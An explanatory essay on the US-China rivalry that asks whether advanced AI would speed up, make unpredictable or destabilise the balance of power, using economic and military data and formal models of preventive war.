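# The China-US AI Rivalry: Would Advanced AI Speed Up or Destabilise a Slowly Changing Balance of Power?

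## The rivalry, the existing balance and the question

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and military budgets, and both hold nuclear weapons. Over about four decades, China has grown from a poor country into the only state that can rival American power in Asia. This is a large shift in the balance of power, meaning the way military, economic and technological capabilities are divided between rival states. The shift was slow enough that both governments could see it coming, debate it, and build ships and alliances in response.

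American and Chinese companies release markedly better artificial intelligence (AI) systems every few months, and some of the people who build them expect machines that outdo humans at nearly all intellectual work within a few years. If one country built such machines first and the other could not quickly follow, the balance of power might shift more in a year than it had in the previous twenty, and nobody can say with confidence in which direction. Would this technology only speed up changes that were already coming, or would it make the future so uncertain that one government brings its plans forward or attacks while it still can? To answer that, we first need to know how the balance has been changing without AI.

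### How slowly the balance has moved

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is the usual first measure, but the result depends heavily on how one converts yuan into dollars. At market exchange rates, China's GDP rose from $14.6 trillion in 2019 to $18.2 trillion in 2021 and was almost unchanged at $18.3 trillion in 2023, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for China*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. For 2025, the International Monetary Fund projected $19.2 trillion for China and $30.5 trillion for the United States, as compiled by Statistics Times (2025). The investment firm DoubleLine calculates that China's economy fell from nearly 74% of the size of the US economy in 2022 to about 63%. It attributes the fall to prices and the exchange rate, as real growth alone would have raised China's percentage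 by about 5.5 points.

The same goods and services usually cost less in China, so economists also compare the two countries at purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences. China overtook the United States on that measure in the mid-2010s, according to World Bank figures published by Our World in Data. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, now puts China's economy 25 to 30% ahead. *Unpacking China's GDP*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, favours the exchange-rate figure for comparing international economic power, and warns that Chinese officials have often inflated their data. The choice is less obvious for military strength, because China pays its soldiers and shipyards in yuan, at Chinese prices.

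Military budgets have converged more steadily. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts American spending in 2025 at $954 billion and Chinese spending at an estimated $336 billion, a ratio of 2.8 to one. Over 2016–25, American spending grew by 11% in real terms and Chinese spending by 62%, which implies a ratio of roughly four to one at the start of that period. The ratio fell from 3.2 in 2024 mainly because the United States approved no new financial military aid for Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as American military spending. Had American spending held level, the ratio would have been about 3.1. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, SIPRI's researchers expect the dip in American spending to be short-lived because Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

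The United States still has far more nuclear warheads than China. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the United States had about 3,700 usable warheads in both January 2025 and January 2026, while China's total rose from about 600 to about 620. They expect China's stockpile to keep growing over the coming decade but remain much smaller than the American one. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia, though it appears to keep most of its warheads in storage.

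Forecasts favour China at sea. *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power*, an August 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs, predicted that China would have more naval ships than the United States by 2030 and a fleet of 450 to 500 ships in about ten years. The US Navy did not plan to reach that size until 2045. Ship counts leave out size and quality, and the essay acknowledges that American submarines were better. Still, shipbuilding plans that run to 2045 suggest how slowly this competition has usually moved.

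The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, combines many such measures into a yearly index of power in Asia. Its 2026 edition scores the United States at 78.9 and China at 73.6, the narrowest gap since the index began in 2018. Shen (2026), in *China narrows US lead in Asia power index*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, reports that Lowy's researchers attribute the narrowing more to American missteps than to Chinese advances, citing weapons stockpiles drained by war and forces moved to the Middle East. Ng (2026), in *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia*, reports that the military gap is also the smallest since 2018, though the United States is still ahead. Part of this narrowing could reverse if the United States refills its stockpiles and moves its forces back. Analysts quoted in CNA's *The US-China power gap is narrowing in Asia* (2026)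 add that the influence Washington has lost has not necessarily gone to Beijing.

### Is China still rising, or has it peaked?

These figures support two incompatible views of which country will gain power relative to the other. The difference matters because a government has a reason to wait if it expects to be stronger in ten years, and to hurry if it expects to be weaker.

Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, argue that China is near its peak and that this makes it more dangerous. They start from a puzzle in the familiar theory that wars come when a rising state overtakes a dominant one: a rising state has little reason to fight early, because its odds improve every year it waits. In their view, the danger comes from a state that has risen fast, acquired large ambitions and a large army, and then sees its growth stall and its rivals unite against it. Such a state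 may grab what it can before the chance disappears. They read Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 this way, and Beckley (2023), in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, extends the argument to 150 years of great-power history.

Their evidence that China fits the pattern is mostly economic. China will lose about 200 million working-age adults between 2020 and 2050. Its official growth rate fell from 14% in 2007 to 6% in 2019, and Brands and Beckley cite studies that put true growth nearer 2%. Total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 1.3% a year on average from 2008 to 2019. Debt passed 300% of GDP before the pandemic. Abroad, the United States and other rich countries were raising barriers to Chinese technology.

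Dollar figures since then support this diagnosis. *China's Moment of Weakness*, the economic research firm Rhodium Group's summary of its 2026 article, dates the peak in China's share of world GDP to 2021, when it was 18.5%. Beijing's latest figures imply a share of 16.7%, and Rhodium thinks the true figure is nearer 15%. The American share rose from 24% to about 26% over the same period. But Rhodium draws a very different lesson about China's behaviour. It argues that China needs foreign markets to stay open because its growth depends on exports, and that this need explains much of Beijing's recent diplomacy. So even people who agree that China has peaked disagree about whether this makes it reckless or careful.

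The 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay, a direct rebuttal to Brands and Beckley, accepts that China's economy will eventually decline but expects the decline to be gradual and slow to affect the armed forces. China has never spent more than 1.9% of GDP on defence, against 3.7% for the United States in 2020, so it could protect the military budget for years. That prediction has held up well so far. SIPRI records a 7.4% rise in Chinese military spending in 2025, the largest in a decade and the 31st consecutive yearly increase, while spending as a share of GDP stayed at 1.7%. Rhodium expects the slowdown to hamper military modernisation, but this is not yet visible in the budget.

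China also has an advantage in scale. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it has twice the manufacturing capacity of the United States, produces thirteen times as much steel and accounts for about 80% of the world's consumer drones. Former American officials Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi make a similar case in *Why America Shouldn't Underestimate Chinese Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), arguing that a new consensus about Chinese stagnation has led Washington to underestimate its rival.

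The two camps are partly measuring different things. China's share of the world economy in dollars could have peaked in 2021 even if its navy and missile force keep growing into the 2030s. But the risk of war depends most on what China's leaders believe, and the peaking argument is weakest on this point. The 2022 essay reports that computer-aided searches of Chinese political and military writing found no sign of the argument that China must act before its window of opportunity closes. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* likewise finds that China's leaders reject the idea that their best days are behind them and believe American dominance is waning. In September 2026, Wu (2026) in *American Power* described Chinese strategists as again debating whether the United States is in irreversible decline. This evidence is consistent but only suggestive,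 because leaders who privately feared decline would be unlikely to say so publicly.

### Where the two countries stand in AI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, though authors set the threshold differently. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all of them. It remains hypothetical. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies think it could arrive within three to five years, while other researchers doubt it. Those who expect it soon rely on scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve predictably as developers add data, model size and compute. *Compute* is the computing capacity available to train and run the models, in practice large halls of specialised chips. *Export controls* are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. The US uses them to restrict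 China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

The American lead is clearest in compute. Segal writes that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, and China had 15%. The analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. China is trying to close the gap with its own hardware. In August 2026, CEPA, a research institute in Washington, cited an estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for compute by 2028.

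The gap is much smaller in frontier models, the most capable systems. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, using its own comparison, found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Both figures predate the models of autumn 2026. They are also hard to interpret, because a difference of a few points on a test may separate a system that can finish a difficult job unaided from one that cannot, or may mean very little.

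Chinese companies do best with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trailed the most advanced models but outperformed its American open-weight rivals. Chinese companies also benefit from lower prices. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that the top American systems were still more capable in August, but that cheaper Chinese ones were increasingly winning customers around the world.

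China's other advantages lie outside the laboratory. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which matters because data centres use so much power. It leads in installing industrial robots, according to Fortune's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026), and its current five-year plan calls for AI throughout the economy. According to JPMorganChase, American companies and officials are betting that the most capable models will bring lasting strategic advantage, while Beijing is betting that wide use in factories, services and foreign markets will count for more. The bank judges that the United States keeps a meaningful overall lead, but that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

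### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that AI will upset the balance of power, they may mean that it speeds up the existing trend, changes the trend's direction, or makes the outcome harder to predict. China's economy is now about 63% of the American one in dollars. As a made-up example, suppose that without AI a forecaster expected 68% in ten years, with a plausible range of 60 to 76%. If AI speeds up the trend, the forecast might rise to 80%. If AI changes the trend's direction, the forecast might fall to 50%. If AI makes the outcome harder to predict, the forecast could stay at 68% while the plausible range widens to between 35 and 110%.

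Whether advanced AI would speed up or reverse the current trend depends partly on whether China is still rising relative to the United States. If American companies reach AGI first and the American economy and armed forces benefit most, people who think China is still rising would see a reversal, while those persuaded by Rhodium would see a faster version of a relative decline that began in 2021. If China instead gained the advantage through its factories and cheap models, the first group would see its rise speed up and the second would see its decline reverse.

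The claim about predictability does not depend on that choice, and recent events give it some support. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Chinese developers were much closer to the frontier than many Americans had assumed. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model that found software flaws the best human experts had missed, and some in China called it a "reverse DeepSeek". These two surprises, in opposite directions, came within about a year and a half, while other measures of the rivalry change by a few per cent a year.

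An unexpected advance in model quality does not by itself change national power, however. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, through uses that cost less than the alternatives, and that it could fail to do so. AGI could therefore arrive while budgets, fleets and warhead counts keep changing at roughly their old pace.

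## Acceleration, volatility and instability told apart

*Drift* is the average direction and speed of change in the balance of power. Drift accelerates when the balance moves faster in the same direction. *Volatility* is how far the future balance may depart from that drift, in either direction. *Instability* is a raised probability of war or severe crisis. Drift and volatility describe where power may go, and instability depends on how governments respond, so any one of the three can change without the others.

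If China doubled the number of warships it launches each year, on a schedule that American satellites could check, the naval balance would shift faster, but nobody would be less sure where it was heading. War would not necessarily become more likely either. *War as a Commitment Problem*, a paper on why states fight when a deal would leave them better off, traces war to shifts in power that are both large and rapid, and the shift from a bigger shipbuilding programme may be neither.

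Two countries could also stay equally strong for decades and still be in constant danger, if either could win by firing first. AI could create this kind of danger without changing the balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that faster development of military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and both sides could lose that time equally.

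Volatility without instability is harder to picture. Most models of how shifting power causes war assume that states know how it will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from both sides' past and present capabilities. War still happens in this model, but less often than older models predict, and a sudden advantage for one side threatens peace less. The paper's tests on actual power shifts and interstate wars support the result.

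Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, reaches the opposite conclusion when uncertainty is large. In this model, a government offers rebels a share of the country's resources. A random shock then makes the rebels stronger or weaker, and either side may reject the offer and fight. War destroys some of the resources, so if the possible shocks are small, some split will satisfy both sides whatever happens. If the two sides start out equal and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, Taylor's formulas imply that such a split exists only if no shock could raise either side's chance of winning above 62.5%. Once uncertainty passes a critical level, the government prefers to risk war, and further uncertainty makes war more likely.

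Taylor designed the model for civil wars in which the two sides cannot renegotiate except by fighting. Washington and Beijing can renegotiate after a shock without fighting, so the model probably overstates the danger for them. The model would fit their rivalry better if an AI breakthrough changed the balance of power faster than diplomats could meet.

The distinction also matters for policy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal to build verifiable limits into AI chips, distinguishes a guarantee that the overall balance will hardly change from a guarantee that no state will lose its nuclear deterrent even if it does. The second would allow drift and volatility and is meant only to prevent instability. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Chinese strategists have a related idea called "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends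 on each power remaining vulnerable to the other.

### A random walk between two powers

A simple model, the random walk with drift, makes the difference between drift and volatility exact. The challenger's share is its percentage of the two countries' combined power, so 50 means parity. Each year the share rises by μ points on average (the drift) and also moves up or down at random, with a standard deviation of σ points (the volatility). Over T years the drift adds μT points. The random movements partly cancel out, so their typical total is σ√T, which grows only with the square root of time.

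If a threshold lies d points above the current share, the chance that the share touches it at some moment within T years is

P = Φ((μT − d) / (σ√T)) + e^(2μd/σ²) × Φ((−d − μT) / (σ√T))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point z standard deviations from its mean. The term before the plus sign is the chance that the share stands above the threshold when time runs out. The rest is the chance that it touched the threshold and fell back.

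A hypothetical challenger has a share of 45 and a drift of 0.3 points a year. With σ = 1, the formula gives 0.264 + 0.115, or a 38% chance of reaching parity within ten years. With σ = 3, it gives 0.417 + 0.278, or about 70%. The formula also gives the chance of a fall to 35 if d is 10 and the sign of the drift is reversed.

| Case | Average share after ten years | Chance of touching 50 | Chance of touching 35 |
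|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (μ = 0.3, σ = 1) | 48 | 38% | about 1 in 19,000 |
| Doubled drift (μ = 0.6, σ = 1) | 51 | 73% | under 1 in a million |
| Tripled volatility (μ = 0.3, σ = 3) | 48 | 70% | 20% |

Doubling the drift and tripling the volatility have nearly the same effect on the chance of parity. Asking only whether China could catch up within ten years would therefore not distinguish acceleration from volatility, which differ in the chance of a collapse.

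The invented drift is realistic in size. According to SIPRI, China's share of the two countries' combined military spending rose from roughly 20% in 2016 to 26% in 2025, a drift of about two-thirds of a point a year. Measured by dollar GDP, however, China's share has fallen by nearly four points since 2022, according to DoubleLine. So even before accounting for AI, the past values of μ and σ depend heavily on the measure of power used.

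### What the model leaves out

The random walk moves in small steps, whereas an AI breakthrough could come all at once. If σ stays at 1 but each year also brings a 2% chance of a 20-point jump, equally likely to be up or down, the yearly variance is 9, the same as with σ = 3. Yet the chance of touching parity within ten years is only about 41%, and the chance of falling to 35 is about 9%. In about four decades out of five, no jump happens and the rivalry looks as calm as in the baseline, so a long quiet record is weak evidence that volatility is low.

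Being ahead also doesn't affect the drift in this model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that a lead in AI might affect it, because an early lead could speed up the development of even better AI and other technologies. Small early differences, some of them due to luck, would then grow into large ones. But if the follower can easily copy each advance, the gap keeps closing and the range of long-run outcomes narrows.

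In the model, both governments have the same accurate reading of the share. Real governments do not, and AI makes the problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so rivals will probably disagree about how it affects the balance. This problem is separate from volatility, because two governments can misread a balance that is hardly moving.

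Finally, μ and σ are fixed here, but states and companies partly choose them. Whether a government would want more volatility depends on what it expects to happen otherwise.

### Who gains from an unpredictable balance?

Higher volatility raises the invented challenger's chance of reaching parity within ten years, but it lowers the chance that the challenger is ahead in year thirty, from 77% with σ = 1 to 60% with σ = 3. The challenger's average share passes 50 after about 17 years and reaches 54 after thirty. A state that expects to win slowly should dislike variance, because bad luck is the main thing that could stop it. The declining leader may welcome variance, because it raises the leader's chance of still being ahead in year thirty from 23% to 40%.

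*Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) proves a related result for a contest in which each player chooses how much randomness to add but cannot change the average direction. Patient players play it safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. The contest has no built-in trend. Where there is a trend, a patient state should care less about who leads today than about who will lead later.

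This implies that if Chinese leaders believe American dominance is waning, as the available evidence suggests they do, they should want slow and predictable competition. An American government that shared this belief should be more willing to gamble. The two countries' behaviour loosely fits this prediction. Beijing emphasises the wide use of AI, while the United States, according to a commentary from CFIR, a Greek foreign-policy website, is making a "concentrated wager" with a greater upside and graver consequences if it fails. But private investors placed most of that wager. Segal reports that private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Investors hoping for profit would have made the same bet even if nobody in Washington feared decline.

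The argument so far also assumes that a government cares only about who is ahead. A risk-averse government, one that will give up some chance of gain to avoid a bad loss, cares how far it might fall. For China's leaders, the worst loss could include losing power at home. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, asks whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party had lost power or that China was no longer a great power. A party that feared this should dislike variance even if it privately thought that China had peaked. If slow decline only made the United States the second power in Asia, a gamble that might leave it at a rival's mercy would not be worth taking. Gambling makes most sense for a declining state when slow defeat would be about as bad as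 sudden collapse.

People also don't reliably gamble when the theory says they should. In his doctoral dissertation, James Ostle used a laboratory experiment to test a model of risk-taking under competition. Most players departed from the best strategy, although all of them would have gained by following it, and the less risk-averse players came closer to it. Laboratory subjects are a weak guide to how national leaders behave, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that a declining power will act as the model predicts.

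The calculation changes again if outcomes cannot be reversed. If the challenger wins for good on reaching 50 and loses for good if it first falls to 35, its probability of eventually winning is 99.8% with σ = 1 but only 77% with σ = 3. Higher volatility therefore raises the leader's chance of permanent victory from 0.2% to 23%, which ought to tempt a patient government. An impatient one, such as that of a president who will leave office within eight years, could reasonably refuse the gamble. Within the first ten years, higher volatility raises the leader's chance of permanent defeat from 38% to nearly 70%, and its chance of permanent victory only from almost nil to about 18%.

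Analysts disagree about whether AI would make any outcome permanent. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* treats the first AGI as a nearly permanent gain for the winner and as fatal for the loser. Dan Wang, a writer on China quoted in another Lowy Institute article, does not see a race with a clear end point and thinks the United States also needs more electricity, more factories and wider use of AI. IAPS takes a middle position. It sees no single threshold and thinks China is unlikely to be disempowered if Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI.

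### How authors have put the claim

The best-known statement of the volatility claim is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He forecast an "extraordinarily volatile and dangerous period" around the arrival of superintelligence. In his account, a century of military progress might take less than a decade (acceleration), and new weapons would repeatedly upset deterrence (volatility). Each side would also have a "tremendous" incentive to strike first, disabling its rival's computing clusters before the rival gained a permanent lead (instability).

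Aschenbrenner thought the size of the American lead would decide how dangerous this period became. A two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would give the United States time to stabilise the situation and offer China a deal. In the random-walk model, a long lead could reduce volatility because it keeps the balance far from parity, so luck matters less. But it could also increase instability, since Aschenbrenner's own argument about first strikes implies that a China watching such a lead grow would have the strongest reason to attack before it was complete.

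His forecasts have a mixed record. In 2024 he rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American laboratories. He expected Western laboratories to stay well ahead by default, but warned that China could compete by building more power plants and stealing algorithms. The warning has so far proved more accurate than the default forecast, since the gap in model quality had narrowed considerably by mid-2026. He expected AGI in about 2027. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible window of 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier. There have been no first strikes on computing clusters, but superintelligence, which he expected to provoke them, has not yet been developed.

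Later authors concentrate on the extreme outcomes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI could bring breakthroughs that surprise rivals, and at worst a "strategic monopoly" that subjects every other state to one state's will. They expect the fear of such a monopoly to tempt some leaders into preventive action. Their argument is about one tail of the distribution, since a small chance of total defeat could frighten a government even if the most likely outcome were a modest change.

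*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains opposing views on whether a faster race would be more dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, uncertain period before AGI, in which states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks acceleration could reduce instability, because a quick transition that rivals could observe might be safer and AGI itself might help governments foresee how a crisis would unfold. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. He notes that outside testing of new models now typically takes days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for months.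 He also notes that the leading developers' policies allow them to relax safeguards if rivals do.

Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to see enough of each other's progress, for example through published test results and records of computing use. She acknowledges that a state hoping for a temporary edge may prefer secrecy. A hard race strengthens that preference, so the fast and visible transition she favours may be difficult to achieve. Her point about ambiguity still holds, since a slower race would not be safer if it were also more secret.

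### Eight scenarios and eight worlds

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), maps several possible futures instead of making a single forecast. It sorts them by whether several actors develop AGI or one leads, and by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. In "The New '90s", a single American-led effort restores American dominance, and in "The AGI Coup", a centralised project leaves both the United States and its rivals weaker. "Cold War 2" looks more like acceleration, as the United States loses its clear economic and military edge and China reaches rough parity. War is the defining outcome only in "Mushroom Cloud Computing", where it stops AGI development.

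Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers and chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood. The scenarios show how wide the range might be but give no way to estimate σ. Pavel and colleagues also assumed that AGI would be transformative, so they included no scenario in which AGI arrives and changes little.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows for smaller changes. It is a Foreign Affairs essay by Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government. They describe eight possible worlds, which come from combining two answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged" (powerful but uneven, with limits), whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the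 frontier.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States stands alone at the frontier |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief period of American dominance |
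| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | AI resembles earlier technologies |

A lasting and dramatic shift in the balance is most likely in Worlds 1 and 2. In Worlds 5 to 8, the balance could keep changing at roughly its present pace. Sullivan and Feldman give no probabilities, but they advise officials to pick the world they think most likely and then check that their policies would not be disastrous in the others. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* also includes a plateau, but there progress was already stalling by 2026, which has not happened.

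Experts disagree sharply about how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI will be in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey that collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (two or three actors) to 100 (dozens). About 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion, with only 10% answering between 40 and 60. The sample was not representative. Among those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older, and the oldest group was much less likely to expect concentration. Respondents may also have understood "diffusion" in different ways. Still, the answers form two clusters, whereas a random walk would produce a single cluster of likely outcomes around the average.

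That pattern suggests a kind of uncertainty that σ does not capture. Each of the eight worlds has its own drift, and nobody yet knows which world we are in. Suppose the invented challenger's drift is equally likely to be +1.3 or −0.7 points a year, with σ = 1. The average is still 0.3, and the range of outcomes after ten years is about as wide as with σ = 3. But after only three years the two paths would be six points apart, with ordinary noise of less than two points, so both governments could probably tell which path they were on. From then on the balance would be fairly predictable, but it would be moving several times faster than before.

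## Why an expected shift in power can lead to war

A government that expects to be much weaker in ten years has a motive to fight now, but that motive cannot fully explain a war. The rival would lose from fighting too, so it has good reason to offer concessions that would make an attack unnecessary. To explain the war, we also need to know why no such offer would work.

### Why war is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each side, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p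 − c_A and p + c_B, which Fearon calls the bargaining range.

If one side becomes stronger, this range shifts but does not disappear. If A's chance of winning rose to 80%, war would be worth $60 to A and nothing to B, and both would prefer any split that gave A between $60 and $100. So a shift in power should change the terms of the deal rather than cause a war.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is private information. Governments know things about their own forces that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to bluff. If both sides were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both.

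The other reason is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself not to demand more. This can happen even if both governments agree on who would win a war today and who would win one next year. The rising state would promise to be generous later if that kept it safe now, but no court or world government can enforce the promise, and both sides know that the rising state will have reason to break it.

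Fearon also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne. *War as a Commitment Problem*, by the political scientist Robert Powell, argues that these are commitment problems too. The two sides could draw lots, each with the same chance of winning as in a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. If they fight instead, it is because neither can trust the other to accept the result if it loses the draw.

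### When the declining state attacks

The *declining state* here is the one that expects to lose from the coming shift, whatever its longer-term prospects. If the United States were about to build AGI, China could be the declining state, even if its navy and economy were growing faster than those of the United States.

Suppose the two states are bargaining over something that yields benefits every year, and that all these benefits are worth 1 in total. The declining state values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit this year. If δ is 0.95, this year's benefits make up 5% of the total and all later years make up 95%. If the declining state fought today, it would win with probability p and suffer losses worth c. Next year its chance of winning will fall by Δ and then stay at that level.

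If the state attacks now, it can expect p − c.

If the declining state waits, the most its rival can offer this year is all of this year's benefits, which are worth 1 − δ. From next year the rival is stronger and offers only just enough to keep the declining state from fighting, which is p − Δ − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most (1 − δ) + δ(p − Δ − c).

The state attacks if

p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p − Δ − c)

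which simplifies to

δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c)

The left side is what the state will lose in later years, and the right side is the most its rival can give it this year to make up for that loss. Fearon derives the same condition in different notation.

For example, suppose p = 0.6, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.95. War is then worth 0.5 to the declining state, which attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 2.6 percentage points in a year. If the chance falls by only 0.5 points a year, the rival can compensate by conceding about 60% of this year's benefits instead of 50%, and can make a similar concession every year. After twenty years, the state's chance of winning has fallen from 60% to 50% without a war. If the same fall came in a single year, the rival would have to offer 240% of that year's benefits, which it does not have.

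The most important result for the debate about AI is that the same total change in the balance of power can be harmless if it is slow and cause a war if it is fast.

### What volatility does in the model

The calculation so far assumes that everyone knows how far the balance will shift. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) studies shifts that may or may not happen, and finds that governments decide whether to go to war based on the shift they expect on average. The table applies this idea to the same example.

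| What the declining state expects next year | Average loss | Share of this year's benefits needed to prevent an attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain loss of 0.005 | 0.005 | 60% | Peace |
| A certain loss of 0.1 | 0.1 | 240% | Attack |
| A 10% risk of losing 0.4 | 0.04 | 126% | Attack |
| Equal chances of gaining and losing 0.4 | 0 | 50% | Peace |
| A 54% chance of losing 0.4 and a 46% chance of gaining it | 0.032 | 111% | Attack |

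In the third case, there is a 90% chance that the state would be fighting over a shift that was never going to happen. The fourth case stays peaceful even though it is far more volatile, with the state's chance of winning either rising to 100% or falling to 20%. Unlike the two sides in Taylor's model of civil war, these states can strike a new bargain every year.

In this model, then, volatility is dangerous only when a one-sided shift becomes foreseeable. The last row shows that an intelligence report could create this danger by raising the rival's chance of winning a gamble from 50% to 54%.

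For war to result, the state that would lose power must also learn of the shift before it happens. If a breakthrough changed the balance overnight, that state would have no time to attack. But CNAS points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into weapons or wealth, which suggests a gap, perhaps of months or years, between a visible lead and usable power. The model implies that this gap would be the most dangerous time.

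All this assumes that governments care only about average outcomes. A risk-averse government would dislike the even gamble, but it would also dislike war, which is a gamble too. Fearon points out that if new military technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care most about survival may become less willing to fight.

### How much weight can the threshold bear?

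The threshold of 0.026 is surprisingly low, given that war would destroy a tenth of everything at stake. It is this low because the declining state cannot avoid that loss by waiting. If it waits, its stronger rival will use the threat of war to extract the same amount in bargaining.

*War as a Commitment Problem* instead assumes that the declining state makes the later offers and so keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. If war would destroy a tenth of the stake and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises to about 0.14. A one-off 10% risk of losing 0.4 would then no longer lead to an attack. The risk would have to be about 35%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to how Washington and Beijing would bargain, so I would trust the model's general finding, that speed matters, much more than any particular number it produces.

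If the cost of war, c, exceeds p, war has a negative expected value. The state would then do better to concede everything than to fight, so it never attacks, however steep its coming decline. The inequality above no longer applies in this case, because it assumes that the rival could push the state below zero. In the example, peace is in fact certain once c reaches 0.55, because even a doomed state is sure to get a generous offer in its last strong year. A nuclear war could easily cost more than that.

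But c measures the losses from war relative to what is at stake. If Beijing believed that losing an AI race meant the end of the Communist Party or of China as a great power, the stakes would be much larger, so the same physical destruction would mean a lower c. Extreme beliefs about AI can therefore make war more likely both by raising Δ and by lowering c.

Even where the condition holds, we cannot infer from the model that war will follow in a particular case. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a crisis ends in war partly depends on chance.

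### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

The attack in this model is *preventive*, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. People often use the word interchangeably with *pre-emptive*, but a state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. The declining state in this model need not expect anyone ever to attack it. In Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. His main example is German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army in 1914.

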